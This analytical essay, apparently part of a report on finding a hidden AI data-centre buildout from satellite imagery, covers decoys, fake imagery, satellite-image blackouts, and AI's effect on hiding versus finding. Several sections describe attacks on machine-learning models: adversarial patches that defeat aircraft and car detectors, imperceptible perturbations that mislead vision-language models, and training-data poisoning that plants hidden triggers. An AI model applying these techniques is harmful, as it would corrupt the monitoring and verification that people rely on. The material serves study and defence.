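Russia has painted outlines of bombers on its airfields, and analysts soon recognised them in commercial images. A painted plane casts no shadow and produces no radar echo of its own. Someone looking for a buildout has months to do so and can check a site again with a different satellite.

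Better decoys could still overwhelm a search. In the hypothetical case, 18 real sites and 95 false positives remained after both filters, a precision of 16%. If the leader adds 1,000 decoys that also pass both filters, the watcher has 1,113 sites to review and precision falls to 1.6%. Reviewing them at ten minutes each takes about 186 hours instead of 19.

The quality of the decoys matters more than their number. Suppose the leader instead clears 10,000 plots of land that pass the first filter but are no harder for the second to reject than other false flags. The second filter removes 99% of them, leaving 100, and precision falls only to about 8%.

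### Patterns that mislead software

An *adversarial pattern* is a marking or image change designed to make a machine-learning model misread an image. A computer finds the pattern by repeatedly adjusting it and keeping the changes that mislead the model most.

The early work on overhead images was digital. In *Adversarial Examples in Remote Sensing* (2018), Czaja, Fendley and colleagues altered satellite image files and considered what happens when a classifier gets several images of the same place, a sensible test because a watcher normally has many. In 2020, Adhikari and colleagues suggested that armies could lay patterns on aircraft and other equipment too large to cover with camouflage nets. In 2022, Du and colleagues put printed patterns on and around real cars.

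In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) report results for three real cars, filmed from about 40 metres up a building and from a drone at about 60 metres. A printed pattern of roughly one square metre on a car's roof cut the detector's confidence to between 20% and 75% of its normal level. Their table credits these results to an earlier publication, so they may be Du and colleagues' figures rather than new ones.

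The conditions favoured the attacker, who knew everything about the detector, a 2018 model called YOLOv3. When Woo and Lee added patterns to images digitally, those around the car reduced the detector's confidence most. Among printed patterns, those on the roof worked better than those around the car. Woo and Lee suggest that small changes in angle and position disrupted the printed patterns around the car.

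Part of the effect may also come from simply covering up the car. In the digital test, the designed roof pattern cut the detector's average precision from 56% to 6%, but a pattern of random colours of the same size cut it to 20%, a drop nearly three quarters as large. Woo and Lee, however, attribute the damage mainly to the design.

None of this shows that the method works from space. One square metre covers about 11 pixels in a 30-centimetre satellite image and a hundredth of a pixel in a Sentinel-2 image. A pattern that satellites could record in detail would probably have to cover much of a roof, and an analyst might notice it. A pattern made only of ink also wouldn't affect a radar image.

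Satellite images from 2023 showed car tyres on the wings of Russian bombers, which may be a cruder attempt to fool AI. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that tyres on the wings made it difficult for many computer-vision models to recognise a plane. She gave no error rates, and people could still recognise the bombers in the images.

### Changes inside the image file

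An attacker who can alter the image file does not need physical disguises such as paint or tyres. In *GeoThreat*, Fu, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested this on models that describe images in words. They changed each colour value in overhead images by at most 16 steps out of 255, which is hard for a person to notice. They were trying to make a model describe a different scene, such as a car park instead of a residential area.

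They used 500 pairs of images and swapped the roles of the two images for a second test.

| Model | Misled in the first test | Misled in the second test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 50.0% | 70.6% |
| GeoChat, made for overhead images | 72.0% | 75.0% |
| TeoChat, made for overhead images | 70.8% | 72.6% |

Fu and colleagues designed the changes on five other image models, so they did not need access to the internals of the models they were trying to mislead. The best of eight earlier methods misled GPT-5-mini in only 30% and 39% of cases. GPT-5-mini is a small model from 2025 and the images were only 224 pixels wide, so the rates may not hold for today's strongest models or for full-size satellite images.

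Checking an image with a second model offers limited protection, because changes designed to mislead one group of models also misled others. Having a person check it is better, because the residential area still looks residential to a human eye. The watcher can also get the file directly from the satellite operator, which gives the leader fewer chances to alter it.

### Poisoned training data

A leader could also try to corrupt the watcher's model before the search begins by *poisoning* it, which means adding altered examples to its training data. The model then works normally except when an image contains a chosen mark, called a *trigger*. A poisoned detector might pass every ordinary test and still miss any building with that mark on its roof.

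Watchers are exposed to hidden triggers in image models because they often train on public image collections or start from models published by others. *The emerging AI battlespace* (He, 2026) cites research on these triggers in satellite-image models, including Brewer, Lin and Runfola (2022) and Dräger, Xu and Ghamisi (2023).

In October 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a trigger in language models with up to 13 billion parameters. The larger models were not protected by being trained on far more clean text. However, the trigger only made the models write gibberish, which is probably easier than making a detector miss one kind of building and nothing else.

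Testing on secret regions, as in the SMART programme, would not expose a trigger absent from the test images. A second detector trained on separate data offers more protection, and an analyst can look at the places where the two disagree.

The leader has to guess which data the watcher will use, plant the examples before training, and then put the trigger on real sites. The watcher may have switched to another model by then. If the watcher discovers the trigger, it can search for that mark to find the hidden sites.

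### Fake satellite images in recent conflicts

One well-documented fake appeared in the first days of the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026. The Tehran Times, a state-aligned Iranian newspaper, posted before-and-after images of American radar equipment in Qatar that it said Iran had destroyed. *Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US-Iran war disinformation* (Chopra, 2026) reports that researchers found somebody had made the picture by using AI to alter a 2025 Google Earth image of a base in Bahrain. A row of cars stood in the same positions in the original and the fake.

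The picture spread in several languages and reached millions of people. About five days into the war, Hindustan Times' *AI-modified satellite images spark new wave of misinformation online amid US-Iran war* reported that the Financial Times had exposed it, so the fake went unchallenged for a few days at most.

Images from the company Planet showed that the American radar system really was damaged, so an analyst who exposed the fake and concluded that Iran had missed would have been wrong. Showing that an image is forged removes it as evidence, but doesn't prove that the claim it supported is false.

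Another fake image appeared to show that American and Israeli jets had struck the painted outline of a plane while Iran kept the real aircraft elsewhere. The coordinates printed on the image were gibberish, and the news agency AFP found SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google adds to images from its AI tools. During a militant attack on the airport in Niamey, Niger, Vantor used its own satellite images to help show that pictures of a burning terminal were fake. Chopra says reports of fake satellite images also followed the four-day war between India and Pakistan in 2025.

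Fake images have fooled professionals too. According to The Decoder's *AI-generated war footage is going viral while real satellite imagery disappears*, Der Spiegel removed several pictures of Iran that were very likely AI-generated, and the same supply of pictures affected Die Zeit, Stern and other German outlets. The pictures, which looked like ordinary photographs rather than satellite images, came through a French picture agency that editors normally trusted.

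A watcher that orders its own images avoids most of these routes. Fakes would still make it harder to convince the public. A research group that can't afford its own images may also have to rely on images that others post.

### How well software spots a fake

*Deepfake Geography* (2025) lists some signs of a synthetic satellite image, such as repeated textures and abrupt changes in terrain. Its detectors were trained on about 134,000 images from two public collections. In *GDD*, Arndt, Dias and colleagues (2026) argue that the fakes in both collections are poor and too similar, so a detector learns the quirks of one collection. One detector they trained on the smaller collection scored 100% on images from that collection but averaged 50% on three others, no better than chance.

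Their own collection contains fakes from eight recent image generators and real images from six sources. They keep some generators and some sources out of the training data because a watcher won't know which tool a forger used.

| Detector | Familiar generators and sources | New generators | New generators and new sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 99% | 89% | 81% |
| DINOv3-sup | 99% | 85% | 82% |
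| Co-Spy | 95% | 86% | 69% |

In the hardest test, DINOv3-sup caught 72% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 7% of the real images. If a watcher ran it on 10,000 images that included 100 fakes, it would catch 72 of them and flag 693 real ones, so fewer than one in ten flagged images would be fake. The watcher could use the flags to choose images for a closer look, but not to declare an image fake.

When a forger alters only part of a real image, the software has to find the altered pixels. A program trained on an older collection of images scored 0.95 on that collection but only 0.27 on the new one, on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines recall and precision. Training on the new collection raised the lower score to 0.80. The program was still weak at detecting objects copied from elsewhere in the same image, probably because a copied building has the same colours and graininess as its surroundings.

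Convincing edits took some effort until recently. *Towards a satellite image manipulation and deepfake localization benchmark dataset* (Arndt, Varshney and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of just 30 altered images, for which people had to choose a sensible place for each inserted object by hand. The follow-up, published three months later, has 2,410 altered images, but some are only random squares pasted into a picture, so the number of convincing fakes grew by less than the total did.

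### Calling a true image fake

Once people know that convincing fakes exist, a leader in AI can dismiss a genuine image of its factory as fake. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call this benefit the *liar's dividend*. Alimardani and Rigot (2026) argue in *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* that generative AI lets every side in a war replace documented facts with lasting doubt. They begin with the American strike on a school in Minab, in southern Iran, on 28 February 2026.

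In a 2024 paper, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno measured the liar's dividend in experiments with more than 15,000 Americans. Politicians who falsely called a scandal misinformation gained support when people had only read about the scandal, but not when they had seen video of it. Satellite images may fall between text and video, since most people can't judge for themselves what one shows.

Detection software could make a leader's claim that a real image is fake more convincing. The detector Co-Spy labelled 46% of the real images from unfamiliar sources as fake. A leader could run a real image through several detectors and publish any result that labelled it fake.

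*Provenance records*, which document where an image came from, can help the watcher respond to fake images. A satellite operator can calculate a short code from an image file and sign it with a secret digital key. Anyone can then use the operator's public key to check that the file is the one it signed. Changing a single pixel changes the code, so this check would expose the edits that Fu and colleagues made, provided the image was signed before they made them.

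A valid signature proves who signed the file and that nobody has changed it since, but the signer may still be dishonest, or the photograph may show a decoy. Watermarks prove even less. A SynthID mark is strong evidence that Google's AI made or altered an image, but many other generators don't add one, so a missing mark is little evidence that an image is real.

Separately held copies of an image, and images of the same site from other satellites, are usually more persuasive than any label. Anyone can download the Sentinel-2 images of Behjatabad from a European archive. To dismiss them, Iran would have to claim that both the archive and an American company had faked images of the same tunnels.

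Dated images can also disprove a denial. When pictures of dead civilians in the Ukrainian town of Bucha appeared in April 2022, Russia said somebody had staged the scene after its troops left. Commercial satellite images from March, when those troops still held the town, showed bodies in the same street.

### How deception changes the odds

In the earlier example, the chance of a suspicious satellite image was 0.9 at a real site and 0.09 at an innocent one, a likelihood ratio of 10. Suppose concealment halves the chance at a real site to 0.45, and decoys raise the chance elsewhere to 0.3. The ratio falls to

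0.45 ÷ 0.3 = 1.5

The imports and job advertisements still multiply the odds by 3 and by 2. Starting from odds of 1 to 99, the watcher now gets 9 to 99, a probability of about 8% instead of 38%.

Deception also makes an image that shows nothing suspicious less informative. Its likelihood ratio rises from 0.11 to 0.55 ÷ 0.7, or 0.79, so the watcher learns almost nothing from it.

| What the leader does | Ratio if the image looks suspicious | Probability with all three clues | Ratio if the image looks clean |
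|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 38% | 0.11 |
| Concealment only | 5 | 23% | 0.60 |
| Decoys only | 3 | 15% | 0.14 |
| Both | 1.5 | 8% | 0.79 |

In this example, decoys do more than concealment to cast doubt on an alarm. Concealment does more to make the absence of an alarm uninformative, so a leader that mainly wants to avoid attention would do better to start with concealment. Decoys suit a leader that expects the watcher to find something and wants the watcher to be unsure what it has found.

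These figures assume that the watcher knows about the deception and adjusts its ratios. A watcher unaware of the deception would still calculate 38%, which is above the one-third threshold from the earlier example, and accuse the leader. It would be wrong about eleven times in twelve. The leader could then show journalists that the hall is empty, which would make the next accusation easier to dismiss even if it were true.

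### What limits deception

A thousand good decoys would be expensive. The servers for one 100-megawatt site cost about $2.1 billion, so servers for 20 sites would cost about $42 billion. If each decoy cost 1% as much as one site's servers, a thousand would add about $21 billion. A leader might be willing to pay that, but the decoys would also take up land, steel and builders that it could have used for the real sites.

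Fooling several kinds of sensor at once is even harder. If each decoy had to give off as much heat as a 100-megawatt data centre, a thousand would use 100 gigawatts, about five times the power of all the data centres Epoch AI tracks. A leader could heat only part of each roof and hope that thermal images were too coarse to show the difference. But a single mismatch may expose a decoy, so the leader would also have to match the radar echo, traffic and power lines of a real data centre, and perhaps add false ship tracks and planted job advertisements.

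Each decoy also needs people to build and guard it, and some of them will notice that no equipment ever arrives. With 50 workers at each, a thousand decoys would involve 50,000 people. Even under the stricter discipline assumed earlier, where each worker has a 0.1% chance a year of posting something revealing, the watcher could expect about 50 such posts a year.

The leader can't withdraw old images. Satellite operators and researchers around the world hold copies, so a roof built today doesn't hide foundations that somebody photographed last year. Old images can also expose a decoy if they show that builders put up the walls but never dug trenches for cables or pipes. This works only if somebody took a picture before the cover went on and the watcher still has access to it.

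Finally, a decoy that the watcher recognises is itself evidence of a hidden buildout. Suppose the watcher thinks there is a 5% chance that the leader has a hidden buildout anywhere, and then finds an empty hall built to look like a weapons plant. If 30% of countries with a hidden buildout would build such a decoy and 1% of other countries would, the likelihood ratio is 30 and the probability rises to 61%. But many armies build decoys to protect ordinary bases from air attack. If 10% of the other countries would have built this one, the ratio is only 3 and the probability rises to about 14%.

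## Keeping access to the data

Even with a perfect detector, a watcher can only search the images and records that somebody supplies. A leader that can cut off the supply doesn't need decoys or adversarial patterns. The United States restricted other people's access to satellite images in both 2025 and 2026. It wasn't hiding an AI buildout either time, but a leader that was hiding one could use the same methods.

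### How a government can withhold images

Satellite companies need permission from the country where they are based. *Blind Spots* (2026), an article in the Columbia Journalism Review, explains the American system. Since 1992, every US operator has needed a licence from NOAA, the federal ocean and weather agency. The licence lets the government order a company to withhold images for national security reasons, a power known as *shutter control*. Because the order goes to a satellite company rather than a newspaper, the constitutional protection of the press mostly doesn't apply.

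The US government has never formally used shutter control. A 2020 revision of the law also requires any restriction to apply to the "smallest area and for the shortest period necessary".

That rule could backfire on a leader with one secret site. Suppose American companies stopped selling images of one area of 1,000 square kilometres with no known base. The watcher would have a thousand squares to check instead of 9.5 million, and one analyst could check them in ten days using images from another country. The leader would do better to withhold a whole region, although more customers would complain.

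Some restrictions are permanent. A 1996 law bars American companies from selling images of Israel that are sharper than those available from foreign companies. Regulators kept the limit at two metres per pixel for years, then lowered it to 40 centimetres in 2020 because foreign companies were already selling images that sharp.

A government can also ask satellite companies to restrict access to their images. Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026) summarises a New York Times opinion piece by the journalist Zach Toombs and Ollie Ballinger, the geographer who looks for illicit cargo transfers in radar images. Ballinger notes that a request from Washington carries great weight because the US government is these companies' largest customer. A country with few satellites of its own can sometimes persuade them too. In May 2024 Ukraine announced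 an agreement with unnamed companies to limit the distribution of images of its territory.

A leader could also block access to satellite images by buying all of them. In October 2001, at the start of the war in Afghanistan, the Pentagon bought all the available time on the only commercial satellite that could photograph the country in high resolution. A leader could hardly do the same now, because Planet alone has more than 200 satellites and companies in Europe and Asia have many more.

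It could still crowd out other customers. Mint's opinion article *Why the Global South needs its own shared space architecture* claims that most of the leading American companies' satellites were working for the US military in March 2026, which left foreign clients waiting, but it gives no figures.

### Closed records and hacked suppliers

A leader has much more control over its own records than over foreign satellites. In late 2021, as new Chinese data laws came into force, the AIS signals that tracking companies received from ships in Chinese waters fell by roughly 90% within weeks. Satellites still picked up some of the ships. Russia stopped publishing detailed trade statistics in April 2022, after its invasion of Ukraine, so analysts had to rely on other countries' records of their trade with Russia.

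Records can also become unavailable for reasons unrelated to secrecy. In November 2022 the EU's highest court ruled that public access to registers of companies' real owners violated privacy, and the Netherlands and Luxembourg quickly closed theirs to the public. A watcher tracing front companies lost the same information as if a hostile government had closed the registers to hide them.

Closing a whole register reveals little about any one site, because it hides thousands of innocent companies as well. But it also deprives banks and foreign investors of records they use to decide whom to trust.

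A leader could also break into the companies that supply the watcher. In 2018 the security company Symantec reported that a hacking group it called Thrip had targeted an organisation that worked on satellite imaging and mapping. The hackers seemed mainly interested in the computers that ran its operations. Symantec traced the attacks to computers in China but didn't show who was behind them.

An intruder could delete images or alter them before the company signs them, but reading the company's order book might be more useful. Customers normally have to order sharp images, so the order book shows which places each customer suspects. A leader that saw three orders for the same valley could cover the site or prepare an innocent explanation before the watcher said anything. A leader that regulates the image company might learn the same thing without hacking. The watcher can hide its interest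 by ordering images of many places or by subscribing to a service that photographs everything, but both cost more.

### MizarVision's pictures of American forces

MizarVision is a Chinese company that uses AI to find and label military equipment in satellite images. It has no satellites of its own. According to FlightGlobal, the company first posted on the social network X on 24 February 2026, while American forces were gathering near Iran.

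On 26 February MizarVision published pictures of aircraft on the deck of the carrier USS Gerald R. Ford, which had just left Crete. The same day it showed American aircraft on the island of Diego Garcia and a second carrier, the USS Abraham Lincoln, apparently meeting a supply ship off Oman. The next day it reported eleven F-22 stealth fighters at Israel's Ovda air base, four of them on the runway. The United States and Israel attacked Iran about 24 hours later. MizarVision also located the radars and launchers of an American missile-defence battery in Jordan, which Iran later attacked.

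The company combined images with other open data. It used flight-tracking software to follow an American patrol aircraft from Bahrain to the part of the Arabian Sea where the Lincoln was operating, and concluded that the plane was probably protecting the carrier.

This shows that a small company can quickly produce work that used to require an intelligence agency. But finding a hidden buildout would be much harder. Most of the equipment stood in the open at known bases. MizarVision followed one carrier from a known port and used a patrol plane to help follow the other. A model can learn to recognise an F-22 from thousands of published photographs, but nobody has photographs of a secret AI-driven weapons plant. FlightGlobal doesn't give MizarVision's recall or false-alarm rate, and a company that chooses which pictures to post will naturally post its successes.

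### Washington restricts the supply

American satellite images were also awkward for the US government. In the first days of the war, journalists used them to show damage to American bases and to investigate the strike on the school in Minab. CJR reports that the Pentagon initially disputed that American forces had hit the school.

The restrictions then grew in stages:

- **6 March:** Planet delayed new images of the Gulf states, Iraq and nearby conflict zones by four days.
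- **9–11 March:** It extended the delay to 14 days and added all of Iran. AsiaOne's *Satellite firm extends Middle East image delay* dates the message to 9 March, and CJR dates it to 11 March.
- **4 April:** Planet told customers it would withhold images indefinitely, starting with those taken on 9 March. It would release individual images for urgent needs or in the public interest.

Planet changed its explanation for restricting Middle East imagery. In March a spokesperson said "It is Planet's decision", according to The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war*. In April the company said the US government had asked all image providers to withhold pictures voluntarily. Its competitor Vantor had also restricted imagery of parts of the region, but told Reuters that the government had not contacted it, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite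 firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images*. Vantor says it decides on such limits itself.

Washington didn't use its legal power, perhaps because asking satellite companies to restrict images was apparently enough. ETV Bharat's *US Satellite Company Planet Labs Announces Blackout On Middle East War Pics* (2026) explains that these companies set up their own procedures for restricting images to avoid penalties under their licences.

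The stated aim of withholding the images was to stop Iran from using them to attack American and allied forces. Sam Lair, the researcher who later compared Behjatabad with missile bases, told CJR that a two-week delay would have solved that problem. He guessed that the indefinite hold had more to do with embarrassing pictures. His argument about timing is persuasive for aircraft and ships, which move, but weaker for fuel tanks and radar buildings, which would be in the same place a month later. However, old images already showed where those were, so withholding new ones mainly hid whether Iran had hit them.

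The hold was also selective. Vantor kept supplying news organisations with images of damage in Iran for a while, but said it had never given them images of American or allied forces. A journalist who relied on Vantor could therefore see damage to Iranian bases but not to American or allied ones. In a search for a hidden buildout, an American supplier with a similar policy might provide excellent images of China but none of a secret site at an American base.

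By early July Planet had released the withheld pictures of Iran. Israel National News' *Satellite photos show scope of damage to Iran* reports about 250,000 pictures covering nearly 800 military sites. LB.ua (2026), a Ukrainian news site citing the BBC, reported that limits remained on pictures of Israel, Lebanon, Iraq and Gaza. By November Planet had restored only part of its Middle East coverage, according to Militarnyi. The House Intelligence Committee had meanwhile asked for a new plan to regulate satellite companies that work for the government, which could make future restrictions easier.

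### The sanctions of 8 May

Washington couldn't ask Chinese companies for the same favour, so it punished them. The State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2026) of 8 May announced sanctions on three Chinese companies and an Iranian arms exporter. It accused each Chinese company of something different:

- MizarVision had published images showing American military activity.
- The Earth Eye had provided satellite images to Iran.
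- Chang Guang, which operates the Jilin-1 satellites, had photographed American and allied bases in response to Iranian requests.

The fact sheet lists MizarVision under a rule against helping Iran with arms, but the only conduct it describes is publishing images. If a research group published pictures of a leader's weapons plants, the leader might similarly accuse the group of helping an enemy. The group could then lose its bank or its image supplier even if nobody proved the accusation.

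Sanctions seem to have had little effect on the Chinese companies. The United States sanctioned Chang Guang in December 2023, but the State Department says the company was photographing American bases for Iran in 2026. IBTimes UK's *Chinese Firms Used AI Satellites to Show Iran Exactly Where US Troops* reports that MizarVision posted the sanctions notice next to its job advertisements. Kevin O'Connell, a former director of the US Office of Space Commerce, said that competitors, including Chinese ones, quickly offered images of the places American companies had stopped covering.

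Washington had more success with its allies. After an American diplomatic note on 26 May, the EU agreed to a 24-hour delay, with no end date, in releasing free Sentinel-1 and Sentinel-2 satellite images of part of the Gulf of Oman, including the shipping lanes to the Strait of Hormuz. Al Jazeera calls this a rare exception to the EU's policy of immediate free access. The decision gave the area's coordinates, so anyone could see which waters the allies considered sensitive.

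### What remains disputed

Whether any of these images helped Iran is much less clear than who published or withheld them.

| Claim | Public evidence |
|---|---|
| MizarVision published labelled images of American forces before the war | Its own dated posts |
| Washington asked companies to withhold images | Planet's message to customers, although Vantor says nobody contacted it |
| Iran used MizarVision's data to plan attacks | An assessment by US officials |
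| An Iranian company used Chinese images to help choose targets | A State Department statement |
| MizarVision's images came from Western satellites | Conflicting statements |

Chomsky reports in *MizarVision publishes AI-processed satellite imagery of U.S. military assets* that officials at the Defense Intelligence Agency believed Iran's Revolutionary Guards were using MizarVision's data to improve their planning of missile and drone attacks. FlightGlobal considered this unclear at the start of the war. The State Department's *Fact Sheet* (24 August 2026) says that the Iranian company Dadenegar used commercial Chinese images for some of its work on targets, but doesn't say whether any came from MizarVision.

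Iran's strikes on several of the places in MizarVision's posts are weak evidence that the posts helped it. Iran had already fired missiles at Al Udeid air base in Qatar in June 2025, eight months before the company's first post, and would probably have attacked the large American bases without the pictures. The posts could have mattered more for equipment that moves, such as the missile-defence battery in Jordan.

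MizarVision doesn't disclose where it gets its images. They may come from Jilin-1, which has more than 100 satellites, some able to show details smaller than a metre. FlightGlobal notes some doubt that these satellites could produce pictures as good as those MizarVision posted. A Chinese research group, the South China Sea Strategic Situation Probing Initiative, compared the pictures with satellites' orbits and said most came from American and European companies. Vantor denied selling images to any Chinese entity. IBTimes UK states as fact that MizarVision bought Western images but doesn't show which company sold them.

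How well a cut-off can work depends on where MizarVision got its images. If they came from American companies, perhaps through resellers, Washington's request could have stopped the supply, but if they came from Jilin-1, the request mostly hurt journalists and researchers. By May, CJR had found no evidence that Iranian forces had used images from any American company, and several outlets had reported that Iran was getting images from China and targeting data from Russia.

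### What a blackout would do to a search for a buildout

A 14-day delay in releasing satellite images protects a moving aircraft carrier but would barely affect a search for a data centre. Two weeks is about 2% of the 20 months it took to complete the first building at Huawei's Horinger campus. Planet's indefinite hold on images of Iran lasted nearly four months, or about a fifth of that construction time, which is long enough to hide the whole period when a fast builder's land is bare.

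Planet withheld its images from April to June 2026, but free Sentinel-2 images showed Iran's tunnels at Behjatabad taking shape. Someone with only the free images could have followed the digging throughout that period, though not in enough detail to recognise a checkpoint.

Planet's hold delayed the evidence but didn't destroy it. Its satellites kept photographing Iran, and customers could see the missing months once the company released the pictures. But many of the sharpest satellites only photograph what somebody orders. If a leader prevents the order, or buys the satellite's time and points it elsewhere, no picture of the site from that month will ever exist. Analysts may need that picture to see what builders put inside a hall before the roof went on.

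The Washington Post showed how to work around a cut-off. Iran had published satellite images of more than 100 strikes on bases used by the United States and its partners. The reporters had obvious reason to distrust these images, so they laid them over older, sharp Planet images and compared them with free European ones, which were too coarse to show every detail but could confirm large changes. They concluded that the Iranian images seemed genuine. They also searched older Planet images and found ten damaged or destroyed structures that the Iranian images didn't include. In total, they counted 217 structures and 11 pieces of equipment damaged or destroyed at 15 American military sites.

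A watcher could use a rival government's pictures of a leader's buildout in the same way. The watcher would need older images of the site to compare them with and a second source that the rival doesn't control.

### Ukraine loses its account

In March 2025 President Trump paused intelligence and aid to Ukraine. The United States also suspended Ukraine's access to a platform that provides unclassified commercial images bought by the US government. Washington ended the pause within days, after Ukraine said it was ready to accept an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire.

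Ukraine lost access to the satellite images because it was using an account that another government paid for and could switch off. It had no right to the images, even though they were commercial. The satellites kept working, and other customers still had their images.

Ukraine faced a similar problem with communications in October 2026. The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* cites officials who said someone in the White House had ordered limits on Starshield, the military version of the Starlink satellite network, which Ukrainian drones use for guidance. A senior American official denied that the president had requested this.

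A cut-off of a few days would hardly slow a search that lasts years, but a leader could time one for the week when the watcher planned to present its evidence and needed a fresh image to answer a denial. The leader could also just threaten a cut-off. A government that depends on the leader's images for its own defence may then decide not to accuse the leader.

### Three watchers compared

How much a watcher has to fear from a cut-off depends mostly on who owns its satellites.

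| | China watching the United States | A middle power that buys images | A research group with free 10-metre images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could cut off its images? | Nobody, short of interfering with its satellites | Its suppliers or their governments | The EU |
| What could it still do after losing its sharp images? | It would probably keep them | Notice large sites in free images | Notice large sites, but rarely measure them |
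| Best protection | Many satellites of its own | Suppliers in several countries | Its own copies and a small budget for sharp images |

**China** is the hardest observer to cut off from the data. The US Space Force said in 2025 that the Chinese military could use more than 500 satellites able to take images or collect signals. An American leader could move equipment indoors whenever one passed over, but it couldn't hide a building. It could more easily block access to the permits and company records that make American data centres so easy to study. China would then still have good images of many large buildings but know less about what was in them.

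If China were the leader, it couldn't stop American and European companies from photographing its territory, but it already publishes far fewer records. It might try to put commercial pressure on image companies that sell to Chinese customers, though the US government has much more influence over those based in the United States.

A middle power can pay for more secure access. Planet Labs' *Planet Awarded Landmark German Federal Contract* (2026) says Germany has bought exclusive use of dedicated satellite capacity for its civil government, with the data stored in Europe. Other customers therefore can't crowd Germany out, and its stored images stay on European soil. But Planet's parent company is American, so Washington could presumably still restrict new images unless the licence or contract prevents it. The announcement doesn't address this.

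Buying from several countries offers better protection. Suppose each supplier has a 20% chance of cutting off the buyer in a crisis. If three suppliers decide independently, the chance of losing all of them is 0.8%. If all three are American and follow the same request from Washington, it is still 20%. Suppliers in France, Finland and South Korea would be more independent, but they might still act together, because all three countries are American allies and the EU agreed to Washington's request over the Gulf of Oman.

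After the suspension in 2025, Vantor and similar companies saw more interest from countries that wanted satellites and data under their own control.

**The research group** depends on the EU's decision to give its images away. The 24-hour delay on images of the Gulf of Oman shows that the EU will restrict them when an ally asks. That delay would make no difference to someone looking for a factory, but a longer one over a larger area would do more damage. The obvious backup is Landsat, the American programme that has provided free images since 2008, but CJR reports that the Trump administration has defunded its next mission. The administration has also told NASA to study whether private companies could take over.

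The group would have to pay for sharp images. According to CJR, the European company Airbus charges in the low hundreds of dollars per image. In the hypothetical search, the first detector flagged about 9,500 squares, and sharp images of them all would cost $1.9 million at $200 each. If the group could do the second round of filtering with free radar images and pictures from other seasons, only 113 places would remain, and sharp images of those would cost about $23,000. The free images would probably make the second filter less accurate, so the actual cost would be higher.

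The group can also save free images while they are still available. Sentinel-2 images come in tiles of roughly 100 by 100 kilometres, each around a gigabyte. A country of 9.5 million square kilometres needs about 1,000 tiles, so one set would take up roughly a terabyte, and twelve monthly sets would fit on a single large hard drive. If the EU later restricted its archive, the group could still check whether a suspicious building had been there the year before. Trade records, company registers and army tenders need far less space and are more likely to disappear.

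## Whether better AI helps the hider or the watcher more

The calculations so far assume that the watcher's tools are about as good as today's. The leader has better ones by definition, and strategists disagree about which side gains more as the tools improve. Most of their debate concerns nuclear missiles and submarines, which move around and would have to be found almost at once by an attacker. A data centre stays in place for years, so some of the arguments apply to a hidden buildout much better than others.

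### The case for the watcher

The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in 2017 that technology was making nuclear weapons much easier to find and destroy. The Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* summarises their case. States have protected their weapons by putting them in hardened silos, moving and hiding them, and building many of them. Silos offer less protection as warheads become more accurate. A warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90% chance by 2017.

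Accurate weapons only help if the attacker knows where the target is, so the argument about hiding depends on sensors. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had enormous difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles. Lieber and Press point out that the United States now has better radar satellites, drones and ground sensors, and can process the data much faster. They still call finding mobile forces a major challenge, and claim only that it is getting easier.

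Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas replied in *New Era or New Error?* (2019) that Lieber and Press's case was incomplete and gave no technically valid basis for thinking that America's own missile submarines were becoming vulnerable.

Critics find the argument weakest where the watcher has to keep track of a moving target. A hidden factory stays in one place, so the watcher can photograph the same site next month or look up last year's picture. But once somebody has found it, a factory's purpose may be less obvious than a missile launcher's.

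### Fog-of-war machines

Military planners have long expected to see everything. In the 1990s, one American leader predicted that by 2025 it would become possible to find and target anything that moved on Earth. Geist and Blumenthal (2019), who quote this prediction in *Military Deception*, expected AI to help the hider more than the watcher.

Their main reason is that the hider has complete data on its own forces, so it can build an accurate model of how they look to a sensor and use it to plan decoys, false radio traffic and the placement of real equipment. Geist and Blumenthal call an automated planner of this kind a "fog of war machine". The finder has to train its software on the data it can collect, which is incomplete and may include material the hider planted.

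They also explain why deception doesn't already dominate warfare. Armies have usually planned it haphazardly, and commanders dislike committing soldiers and equipment to a trick that may fail. If the enemy sees through the trick, the army is worse off than if it hadn't tried. AI could make the planning systematic and cheaper, but it wouldn't remove the risk that the enemy sees through the trick.

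Deception can work by making a watcher believe something false or just by leaving it confused. Edward Geist's 2023 book, *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, calls the second kind "engineered multistability", a situation that several explanations fit equally well and that nobody can quickly settle. Insight Turkey's review of the book describes it as moving the contest from destroying an enemy's forces to impairing its view of them. The military complex near Beijing shows how much confusion a large building site can cause without any such planning. A leader that designed a site to look equally like a barracks, an office park and a data centre could presumably cause more.

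A leader trying to hide knows everything about its own factories but much less about what the watcher can see, especially if the watcher has secret satellites or an informant. The American navy could track Soviet missile submarines in the 1960s partly because the Soviets didn't know it could. If a fog-of-war machine models the wrong sensors, the deception it produces may not fool the ones the watcher actually uses.

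Later writers mostly restate both sides. The Australian Department of Defence's *Fighting Artificial Intelligence Battles* calls AI's main military use "find and fool", because AI is better than people at picking objects out of clutter but is also easy to mislead. *The Future of Deception in War* (2025), which draws lessons from Ukraine, lists AI and uncrewed systems among six technologies that make deception both harder and easier. RAND's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues, 2026) treats hiding against finding as one of the four competitions and advises the American military to look for ways to use AI in deception. Geist is one of its seven authors, so it adds little independent support for his view.

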